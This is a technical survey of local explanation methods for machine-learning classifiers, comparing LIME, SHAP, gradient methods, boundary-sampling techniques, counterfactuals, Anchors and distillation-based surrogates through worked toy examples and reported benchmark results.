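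LIME's attributions depend on its kernel, as they did for the two-word review. If absent features are set to 0, a very narrow kernel gives (2, 1), the same as occlusion, and a very wide one gives (1.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values. With more than two features, even a very wide kernel generally does not reproduce the Shapley values.

### The common form

Han and colleagues write all eight methods as a search for the surrogate g with the smallest expected error:

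g* = argmin E[ℓ(s, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the query point x, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ is the surrogate's error on the resulting neighbour. It is the squared difference between either the classifier's and surrogate's scores or their gradients.

| Method | Neighbours | What the surrogate matches | Result at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients | (4, 1) |
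| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradients | (7, 1) |
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Scores | (7, 1) |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number very close to 1 | Gradients | (4, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | x with one feature removed | Drops in score | (2, 1) |
| LIME | x with random features removed, fewer removals weighing more | Scores | From (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) |
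| KernelSHAP | x with random features removed, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Scores | (1.5, 0.5) |

KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way to compute Shapley values by regression. They proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty and weights a neighbour with k of its d features present by

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at the query point and at the baseline. With ten features, a neighbour that lacks only one feature weighs 70 times as much as one that lacks five. But a neighbour that has only one feature weighs just as much as the one that lacks only one. KernelSHAP is therefore not local in LIME's sense, since an almost empty input counts as much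 as an almost intact one.

SHAP users don't set a kernel width, but they still have to choose what replaces an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score given the values of the features that are present. They often treat the features as independent to make this easier to compute. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated. For example, if the bank's form asks for age and years of employment, a 19-year-old's missing years of employment could be filled in from other 19-year-olds or from applicants of any age.

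Some of the eight methods fit the common form only loosely. Han and colleagues' definition requires the surrogate and the classifier to take the same inputs. They say that fitting a surrogate with on/off inputs to a classifier with continuous ones, as LIME does, "is not true function approximation". Occlusion fits even less well, because its surrogate matches drops in the score rather than the score itself. If the score is x₁x₂, occlusion predicts both drops at (1, 1) perfectly, but its two coefficients sum to 2 while the score is 1. The framework is most useful as a list of how the methods differ, and less convincing as proof that all eight approximate the classifier.

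Several well-known methods fall outside it. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet change how gradients pass back through a neural network, and they can produce much the same picture for a network with random weights as for the trained one. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also use modified rules, which Sundararajan and colleagues show can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey, however, list the standard versions as not having this problem. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using a network's internal feature maps.

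*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) proves that an attribution can always be written as a weighted sum or integral of feature effects if it is continuous and if the attribution for a sum of two scores is the sum of their attributions. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME meet both conditions, but standard Grad-CAM does not, because it sets negative values to zero at the end. The weights can differ between methods, so sharing this form doesn't make the methods' attributions comparable.

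*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond input features. For example, researchers have fitted linear models that predict a classifier's output based on which examples it was trained on. This is LIME's regression with training examples in place of words, but each neighbour is a different training set, so it requires training a new classifier.

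### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

SmoothGrad averages slopes and C-LIME fits a line to scores, yet Agarwal and colleagues proved that they converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows. For a single feature, with normal noise ε of standard deviation σ, the reason is an identity known as Stein's lemma:

E[s′(x + ε)] = E[ε · s(x + ε)] / σ²

The left side is SmoothGrad. The right side is the covariance of the noise and the score, divided by the variance of the noise, which is the slope of a least-squares line. The identity follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density is the density multiplied by −ε/σ².

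No other noise distribution has this property. With uniform noise of the same variance, SmoothGrad still gives 7 for x₁ in the cubic example, but C-LIME gives 5.8.

Because C-LIME needs only a classifier's scores, someone who can query the classifier but can't compute its gradients can still use it to obtain the SmoothGrad explanation, though this takes more queries. In the proofs, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad.

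Agarwal and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained on simulated data, on the finances of 10,503 Polish companies and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. The two explanations were very close to each other with about 100 samples, far fewer than the proofs require. But these networks had at most 15 input features, so the tests don't show how many queries an image with thousands of pixels would need.

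They also proved that more noise makes both explanations more stable when the query point moves. But in the cubic example, the coefficient for x₁ is 4 + 3σ², so more noise also moves it further from the slope at the query point.

The equivalence holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. However, Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background.

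### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no single explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the surrogate family can represent the classifier. Let D be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best surrogate in the family. If an explanation has a small error throughout one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same query point where its largest error is at least D.

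To prove this, we can draw the new neighbours from the straight line between the query point and the input where the explanation's error is greatest. The largest error in this neighbourhood is then the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least D because even the best surrogate has an error of D somewhere.

For example, let the score be x² for x between 0 and 2, and measure error as the absolute difference. The best straight line has a maximum error of 0.5, so D is 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which is off by at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of the query point. Between 1 and 2, this line's maximum error is 1, as the theorem requires, but its average error is only 1/3. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an explanation is bad on average, even in a neighbourhood chosen to make its maximum error large.

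The theorem implies that asking for the best explanation of a non-linear classifier makes little sense until someone has specified the neighbourhood. It doesn't guarantee that the difficult neighbourhood matters to anyone, since the worst input could be implausible, such as a 19-year-old with twelve years of employment. It also doesn't show that every method beats every other somewhere. The theorem concerns one fixed explanation, while a method such as LIME can fit a new surrogate when the user changes the neighbourhood.

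To illustrate this, Han and colleagues trained neural networks on two datasets. One contained 2,938 yearly records of countries' health and economic data, used to predict life expectancy. The other contained 9,871 applications for home equity credit, used to predict whether the applicant would fall 90 days behind on payments. For 100 test points, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction moved. If a method ranks features well, changing the lowest-ranked ones should move the prediction only a little.

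When the test replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When it added normally distributed noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. In both cases, the best methods were those whose own neighbours most resembled the test's altered inputs. The choice of filler can similarly change the ranking in the deletion test.

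These networks may have been nearly linear. They were 75% accurate on the credit data, against 74% for logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final conversion to a probability. A weighted sum alone would produce the same split, so the experiment provides little evidence about strongly curved classifiers.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared six ways to sample neighbours for 250 predictions on Adult, a census dataset. Switching from LIME's own sampling to sampling that kept the features' joint distribution changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of cases. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's neighbours as unusual, compared with 10% of held-out real records. The two sampling methods differed in both scale and construction, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the rankings.

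### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose model recovery as a rule for users who must choose a neighbourhood. When the classifier belongs to the same family of models as the surrogate, the explanation should reproduce the classifier. For a linear classifier, this means returning its weights.

SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass this test for continuous features. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed this for every method except C-LIME by explaining 100 predictions of a linear regression on the life expectancy data. For continuous features, they therefore recommend the three methods that add noise. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They conclude that none of the eight methods is suitable for features with several separate values,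 such as a number of children.

They also computed each of the seven methods on a neural network in two ways, with standard software and by minimising the matching loss, and the two gave very similar explanations. SmoothGrad and the gradient resembled each other, and the other five methods formed a second cluster. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all as variants of gradients, but in these tests LIME and integrated gradients behaved much more like occlusion.

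On/off methods fail the recovery test on some continuous features because they try each feature only at its query value and its baseline value. Suppose the score is sin(πx), the query point is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. The score is zero at both points, so switching the feature on and off doesn't reveal the hump between them.

For a linear classifier, however, both answers are legitimate. The loan applicant's weight of 0.009 per $1,000 is how much her score would rise if she saved another $1,000. Multiplying it by her current $4,000 gives 0.036, which is how much her savings already raise her score compared with an empty account. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss would make integrated gradients return the weight instead, so the method fails the test partly because of a difference in units.

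Multiplying by the input value has a side effect for images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the explanation can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

A more serious objection is that real classifiers are rarely linear, and the recovery test doesn't distinguish between methods that pass it. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both recover linear models perfectly, but they return 7 and 4 for the same feature of the cubic. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any linear surrogate near a point where the classifier curves. The bound shrinks with the square of the neighbourhood's radius but never reaches zero. In the cubic example, the gradient's prediction is off by 0.031 when x₁ rises by 0.1, and by 4 when it rises by 1. Model recovery is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it doesn't show how far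 from the query point a user can trust the surrogate.

An explanation that recovers a classifier's weights can also highlight features that people wouldn't consider important. Suppose one sensor records a useful signal mixed with background noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good linear classifier will subtract the second reading from the first, so the second gets a large weight even though it contains no information about the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats weight on suppressors as a fault in an explanation and notes that LIME can produce it. If the goal is to recover the model, however, the explanation should include that weight, because the classifier uses the feature.

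Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive value from a complete method such as SHAP or integrated gradients doesn't generally mean that increasing the feature will raise the score. For example, the score 3x − x² equals 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0 any complete method must give the feature +2. But the slope at x = 2 is −1, so a small increase lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then query the classifier directly. To find out whether another $1,000 would help the applicant, someone with access to the bank's model can add $1,000 to her application and run it again.

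## What do samples at the decision boundary reveal?

If the model still refuses the applicant after someone adds $1,000 to her balance, the test shows only that $1,000 is not enough. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to class labels has no differences to explain when every neighbour receives the same class as the query point. Several methods therefore find the decision boundary first and sample there.

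Suppose a classifier with two features assigns every point inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin to class A and every point outside it to class B. If the query point is (0.5, 0), all neighbours sampled within 0.3 of it lie inside the disc and belong to class A. A linear surrogate fitted to their labels has a slope of zero for both features. It agrees with the classifier on every neighbour but does not explain the decision.

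The nearest boundary point is (1, 0). Samples within 0.3 of that point fall on both sides of the boundary, and the straight line that best separates them, almost exactly x₁ = 1, misclassifies only about 3% of them. The line is badly wrong farther away, where it puts (0, 1.5) and (−2, 0) in class A. It reflects only the shortest way out of the disc, so it gives x₂ no weight, although raising x₂ from 0 to 0.87 would also change the class.

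Near the centre of the disc, even the direction of the shortest path to the boundary is close to arbitrary. For a query point at (0.01, 0), the nearest part of the boundary gives the line x₁ = 1, while for (0, 0.01) it gives x₂ = 1, so two almost identical inputs would get explanations based on different features.

LIME avoids the flat surrogate by fitting scores rather than labels, but it can still mislead. Let r be the distance from the origin, and let the score for class A be 1/(1 + exp(4(r² − 1))). At the query point the score is 0.95, and its slope along x₁ is only −0.18. The score falls to 0.5 at x₁ = 1, where the slope is −2, but a straight line with the query point's slope would not reach 0.5 until x₁ = 3.

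### Searching outwards from the query point

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced Growing Spheres, a search that needs only the query point and the ability to run the classifier. It draws random points in a small ball around the query point. If any of them has a different class from the query point, it halves the radius and tries again, in case part of the boundary is closer. Once all the sampled points share the query point's class, it samples thin shells farther and farther out until it finds points of another class, and keeps the closest one.

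A second stage makes the result easier to read by undoing changes, smallest first, as long as the class stays different. If the search on the disc returned (1.01, 0.04), this stage would reset x₂ to 0, because (1.01, 0) is still in class B. Resetting x₁ as well would return the point to class A, so the final explanation would be "raise x₁ by 0.51".

Random search gets harder as the number of features grows. In an image with 784 pixels, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the decision boundary. Even with 10,000 points per shell, as in the 2017 experiments, the first point found across the boundary can be several times further from the example than the boundary's nearest point.

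Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) built a surrogate method on the Growing Spheres search. They drew new samples from a ball around the point that the search finds, then fitted a linear model to the classifier's labels for those samples. They compared this method with LIME at its default kernel width and at a narrower width tuned to each dataset, using random forests as the classifiers. The scores below are AUCs for points in a small ball around the query point. AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other.

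| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the four real datasets, narrowing the kernel helped little or not at all, so moving the samples gave a benefit that reweighting them did not. However, AUC can be computed only when the test ball contains both classes, so a small ball around a point deep inside one class can't be scored. The test is therefore informative only for query points already near the boundary. Laugel and colleagues mention this problem and leave it to later work.

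Poyiadzi and colleagues also object that the method has no rule for the size of the ball around the boundary point, and that a single boundary point may not capture a boundary that surrounds the input in several directions, as the disc's boundary does.

A simpler search moves along a few straight lines from the query point until the class changes. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, called BorderLIME, for a bank that must prove it computed an explanation correctly without revealing its model. Every query lengthens the cryptographic proof, so filling whole shells with samples would make it too long. On three income and credit datasets, BorderLIME's explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's. Producing a proof took 4.85 minutes with BorderLIME and 1.17 minutes with LIME.

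### Selecting and breeding neighbours

Another option is to generate samples in the usual way and discard the unhelpful ones. *US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024), developed for tabular data, keeps samples that are close to the query point and whose predicted probabilities place them near the boundary. This filtering can only choose among the samples it starts with. If they all lie within 0.3 of the disc's query point, the least certain ones are near (0.8, 0) and still belong to class A. The method also relies on the classifier's probabilities being a good guide to where the boundary is.

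A related approach picks neighbours one batch at a time, choosing those expected to be most informative for fitting the surrogate. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* compares such strategies with LIME by measuring how much an explanation changes relative to a change in the input. LIME scored 52.44 and the best strategy scored 0.84, where lower scores mean more stable explanations.

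LORE, the rule-based method of Guidotti and colleagues, breeds its neighbours with a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the query point, then repeatedly swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random and keeps the best results. It does this twice, for 1,000 neighbours in total. One run favours close neighbours with the same class as the query point, and the other favours close neighbours with a different class. The score for a neighbour z in the second run is

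1[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

Here b is the classifier's decision, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term stops the algorithm from returning the query point.

LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and extracts two kinds of rule from it. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is refused a loan. The applicant's path through the tree gives the reason for the refusal: age at most 25, a clerk's job and income at most 900. To find what would reverse the decision, LORE looks for paths that lead to approval and keeps those with the fewest conditions the applicant fails. In this tree, either an income above 900 or a different job would be enough.

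These reversals are much less reliable than the reasons. Across three datasets and three types of classifier, the tree's predictions matched the classifier's on 96% of query points. But when Guidotti and colleagues changed an input in a way that should have changed its class according to the tree, the classifier's prediction changed only 59% of the time. With neighbourhoods made by simpler methods, it changed between 35% and 50% of the time.

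The breeding scores may explain part of this. Neighbours in the query point's own class score best when they are close to the query point, not when they are close to the boundary. On the disc, these neighbours would gather around (0.5, 0) and those in the other class just outside (1, 0), so a tree could separate the two groups perfectly at x₁ = 0.75. LORE moves a value only just past the tree's threshold, so its recommended point would still be in class A. Running the classifier once on each recommendation would catch the error.

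### Bracketing the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, locate the boundary from both sides. They use adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for a very small change that makes a classifier switch class. ABLE works in three steps:

1. It adds noise to the query point to create 150 neighbours, all within a distance of 0.2.
2. It attacks each neighbour until the class changes, then attacks the resulting point until the class changes back. The two end points form a pair with the boundary between them.
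3. It fits a logistic regression to the 300 points and reads the coefficients as the explanation.

If there are more than two classes, the return attack targets the neighbour's own class, because it might otherwise end in a third one.

Starting the attacks from 150 places spreads the pairs along the boundary. For the disc, the attacks would reach an arc of up to about 24 degrees on either side of (1, 0), and the fitted line would again be close to x₁ = 1. If the attacks started from the centre, they would reach points all around the circle, and no straight line could separate the points inside it from those outside.

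Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets with three neural network architectures, 18 models in all. Of the four attacks they tried, PGD, FGSM and a version of DeepFool need the network's gradients, while HopSkipJump uses only queries. They compared ABLE with methods including GLIME, which samples close to the query point, and CALIME, which generates neighbours that respect causal relations between features. They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities. For stability, they compared the five top-ranked features before and after a slight change to the input, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

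| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, DeepFool | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.4–1.4 |
| ABLE, FGSM | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.1–4.1 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| US-LIME | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.1–0.4 |
| CALIME | 0.61 | 0.44 | 52–65 |

The best of ABLE's four versions for each model had the highest fidelity on 16 of the 18 models, but this gave ABLE four chances to win against each competitor's one. The PGD version alone still beat every competitor on 15 models, and the HopSkipJump version alone did so on 12.

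A bigger concern is that Khadka and colleagues scored each method's fidelity on neighbours from its own sampling procedure. ABLE's test points were therefore all within 0.2 of the query point, while LIME had to match the classifier over a different and generally wider region. A classifier is usually easier to approximate over a smaller region, and ABLE's own fidelity fell slightly as its radius grew. The gap between 0.91 and 0.50 partly reflects this difference in regions.

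The high R² is also surprising in theory, because samples at the boundary show where the class changes but not how confident the classifier is on either side. Two classifiers can have the same boundary even if the score changes abruptly there in one and gradually in the other. If the attacks were exact, ABLE would get the same labeled points from both classifiers and fit the same surrogate, whose probabilities could match at most one of them.

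ABLE ranked first outright in stability for eight models and tied for first on four more. The car dataset accounts for two of the ties and one of the outright wins. It has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and the lowest possible score is 0.67. GLIME's average stability matched that of the HopSkipJump version.

The number of queries and the running time depend on access to the model. Khadka and colleagues put the FGSM version at 300 queries, compared with the 5,000 samples that LIME typically uses. The 300 counts one query for each training point, and the attack also needs gradients, which an outsider can't compute. HopSkipJump has to find the boundary's direction through repeated queries, and it took about 20 times as long as LIME. An auditor inside the bank could use FGSM, but someone with access only to the bank's decisions would need HopSkipJump.

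A straight line still cannot follow a curved boundary. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines sampling from a ball with a surrogate that can curve, and reports lower errors than LIME on all its datasets. For the disc, such a surrogate could follow more of the arc, but it would no longer give a single weight for each feature.

### Counterfactuals

The point that a boundary search finds can serve as the explanation by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such counterfactuals for three purposes: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to alter future ones. The basic problem is to find

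x* = argmin c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where c is the cost of moving from the query point x to x′. Growing Spheres uses the distance between them plus a penalty for every feature that changes. Unlike a surrogate's prediction, a counterfactual found this way is correct by construction, because the search has already run the classifier on it.

Laugel and colleagues applied Growing Spheres to a random forest that predicts whether an article on the website Mashable will get more than 1,400 shares. The forest predicted that one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would be unpopular. The prediction would have been reversed if the least popular Mashable article it referred to had received 2,016 more shares and the most popular articles using its keywords had received 913 more on average. For 80% of the 11,893 test articles, changing nine or fewer of the 58 features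 was enough to change the prediction.

Laugel and colleagues also explained a classifier that distinguishes handwritten eights from nines. Many of the pixels changed in a nine were at the lower left, where closing a loop turns it into an eight. Others were in the top right corner, where the changes make no sense to a person, and the altered digit still looked like a nine with some noise added. The classifier was very accurate on ordinary digits, with an AUC of 0.98. Laugel and colleagues accept such absurd counterfactuals as information about the classifier, but these counterfactuals are useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

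### When a counterfactual is easy to find

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) separate two conditions: the boundary should be close, and there should be real examples of the other class nearby. They studied classifiers with two parts. A pretrained encoder turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear model called the head assigns the class. Their search changes the embedding, not the image or text itself.

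They estimate the distance to the boundary as

d ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where z is the embedding and g is the gap between the raw scores of the two leading classes. For the disc classifier with the score given earlier, the gap at (0.5, 0) is 3 and the length of its gradient is 4. The estimate is therefore 0.75, while the true distance is 0.5. The error comes from curvature, so with a linear head the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary between those two classes. To measure support, Gemou and colleagues use the distance from the embedding to the 20th nearest example of the runner-up class.

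The search starts at each embedding and moves towards the runner-up class for a limited number of steps, within a fixed radius. Accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the search would succeed. On handwritten digits, two encoders whose accuracies differed by one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. Distance to the boundary predicted success much better, and adding the measure of support improved the predictions further.

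Gemou and colleagues retrained only the head on the same embeddings of film reviews, changing nothing but the random starting weights. The resulting heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates varied by up to 33 points. If a bank retrained its model this way, an applicant could lose a nearby counterfactual even though the model was no better or worse at predicting repayment.

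Some of this variation may come from the search. With a linear head, the size of each step is proportional to the size of the head's weights, so the search moves a shorter distance in the same number of steps when the weights are small. A fixed radius is also a larger relative change in an embedding with a smaller scale. However, the rankings of the models changed little under other optimisers, including Adam, which largely removes the effect of weight size on the steps. The more serious limitation is that a successful change to an embedding may not correspond to any image or review that someone could produce.

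### Rules under which the decision holds

A counterfactual identifies a change that reverses the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look instead for conditions that keep it in place. They call a rule made of such conditions an anchor and describe it with two numbers:

- **Precision** is the share of neighbours satisfying the rule that get the same class as the query point.
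- **Coverage** is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

In the formal version in *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. τ is usually 0.95. The method can only estimate precision by sampling, so it builds the rule one condition at a time and draws more samples where the best candidate is still unclear. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, since shorter rules tend to cover more. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced an earlier version, also looked for the shortest rule, using length as a measure of the reader's effort.

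For the two-word review "not good", a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels every neighbour that keeps "not" as negative, and "good" alone as positive. The rule "contains *not*" therefore has a precision of 1. If "not" has an even chance of being deleted, the rule "contains *good*" has a precision of only 0.5. The anchor is therefore "not", and finding it doesn't require choosing a kernel width to settle the sign of a coefficient.

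For the disc, one possible anchor is the square with both features between −0.7 and 0.7, which lies entirely inside class A. If inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2 on both features, the square covers 12% of them. Extending its limits to ±0.83 lowers the precision to 95% and raises the coverage to 17%. Unlike the line x₁ = 1, this rule also restricts x₂, because keeping the input in class A requires limits on both features.

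Anchors still depend on the neighbourhood. If all the samples come from within 0.3 of (0.5, 0), the rule with no conditions has a precision of 1 and is as uninformative as the flat surrogate.

In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations. Readers can see which inputs an anchor's rule applies to, but they have to guess where the weights in a linear explanation hold. However, an anchor may apply to very few inputs. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports that anchors had fairly high coverage for single decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex combination of trees. The paper's own method covered more inputs for LightGBM on every dataset it could run on, but it doesn't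 guarantee a minimum precision.

Repeated runs can also return different rules. Guidotti and colleagues ran Anchors ten times on each input. For one classifier of German credit applicants, the features in the rules overlapped by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.82 for LORE.

### Behaviour at the query point or a change of decision?

Researchers disagree about whether a local explanation should describe the boundary. Yadav and colleagues call explanations "vacuous" when all the neighbours belong to one class. Laugel and colleagues hold that a surrogate is meant to approximate the boundary, so it needs samples from both sides. Their case is strong if the user wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another, because inputs that all receive the same class offer no contrast.

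A flat surrogate can still be informative. For the disc, it correctly shows that no change smaller than 0.3 affects the class. Moving the samples to the boundary loses this information. The query points (0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0) both get the line x₁ = 1, although the first is five times as far from it. A boundary explanation should therefore include the distance to the boundary, which the search has already measured.

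Whether a user needs the local slope or a counterfactual depends on how the score is used. If a bank uses it to set an interest rate, every small change matters, so the slope at the applicant's own point is useful to her. If the bank only approves or refuses the loan, the slope doesn't help her unless following it takes her score across the threshold. A verified counterfactual shows her more directly than any surrogate what change would alter the decision.

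A regulator may need a counterfactual even when the person it describes can't act on it. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a classifier scores criminal defendants for risk. LORE's explanation for one high-risk rating includes the defendant being African-American, and it lists a different race among the changes that would reverse the rating. That could be grounds for contesting the decision, once someone has confirmed it by running the classifier on the altered record.

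The relevant part of the boundary also depends on which features can change. If x₁ in the disc example stands for something fixed, such as age, the nearest reachable boundary point moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87). A surrogate fitted there gives x₂ about 1.7 times the weight of x₁, whereas the surrogate at (1, 0) gave x₂ no weight. The person asking must therefore specify which features can change before the search begins.

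## What does distillation add to a local surrogate?

A surrogate is a copy of the classifier, and distillation is a general machine learning technique for training one model to copy another. A student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, with or without the correct answers. Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015. The usual aim is compression, where the student is a small neural network that runs faster than the large one it copies.

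Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, write the goal as finding the student g that minimises

Σ (yⱼ − g(xⱼ))² + μ Σ (t(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))²

Both sums run over the training examples. Here yⱼ is the actual outcome (such as whether borrower j repaid), t(xⱼ) is the teacher's output, and μ sets how much weight the teacher gets.

LIME's objective is a special case of the distillation objective, with the classifier as the teacher. It omits the first sum, so only the teacher's outputs matter, and replaces the training examples with neighbours of the query point, each weighted by its closeness. It also restricts g to a weighted sum of interpretable features.

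Several of LIME's choices are therefore optional. The student doesn't have to be a weighted sum, the real outcomes could go back in, and one student could serve every query point instead of a new one for each. The two-word review "not good" shows what a larger student gains and what it costs. Adding one term for the two words together gives

score = 0.5 + 0.4 · good − 0.2 · not − 0.6 · (good and not)

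The sum with the extra term matches the classifier on all four versions of the review, while the best equally weighted sum without it is off by 0.15 on each. But "good" no longer has a single weight, because its effect depends on whether "not" is present. A reader can keep track of that dependence for two words, but a text of 20 words has 190 pairs of words.

### Surrogates that can bend

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree whose splits are gradual. Its method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to the weighted neighbours and converts it into an equivalent neural network. It then replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve and adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together. The paper tests the method on eight datasets, using it to explain a neural network with four hidden layers. The table reports fidelity as R² and stability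 as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means they all point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
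| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every dataset except Ames housing. Its stability usually dropped only a little, but it fell to 0.82 on the digits. The paper suggests that such variation can raise the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That does little to help someone who receives only one explanation and can't tell whether it is a good one.

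The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't require fresh neighbours, so a flexible surrogate can score well by memorising the neighbours it was fitted to. Better sampling can also achieve some of the gain without a more complex surrogate. In the same tests, GLIME, which fits a straight line to neighbours close to the query point, scored 0.83 on breast cancer and 0.91 on Ames housing, ahead of the neural tree on both.

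*Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives a cleaner comparison because its baselines let us separate the effect of the sampling from that of the surrogate. Its method, HF-LIME, samples neighbours by picking a random direction and then a random distance, so close neighbours are common and the samples need no weights. LEMON, a 2023 method, samples the same way but fits a straight line. HF-LIME fits a sum of hinges, which are functions such as max(0, balance − 5,000) that stay flat up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line.

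The paper measures each surrogate's error on 50,000 new points around the query point, for five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. For a random forest trained on the wine data, with a kernel width of 0.5, the errors were 0.185 for LIME, 0.082 for LEMON and 0.030 for HF-LIME. The straight line beat the hinges in only two of the 90 combinations. The paper's stability measure is how much the error varies from one query point to another, so it doesn't show whether a second run would return the same explanation.

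A more faithful surrogate helps the user only if the explanation drawn from it keeps that fidelity. NDT-LIME's theory defines the explanation as the surrogate's gradient at the query point, which is again one number per feature, so the user never sees the curved surface that makes the surrogate more faithful. Even a surrogate that matched the classifier perfectly would give the user only the classifier's gradient, which misleads over larger changes wherever the classifier curves. According to the paper, a user can instead trace the path from the root of the tree to a leaf, but the splits are gradual, so every input goes partly down every branch.

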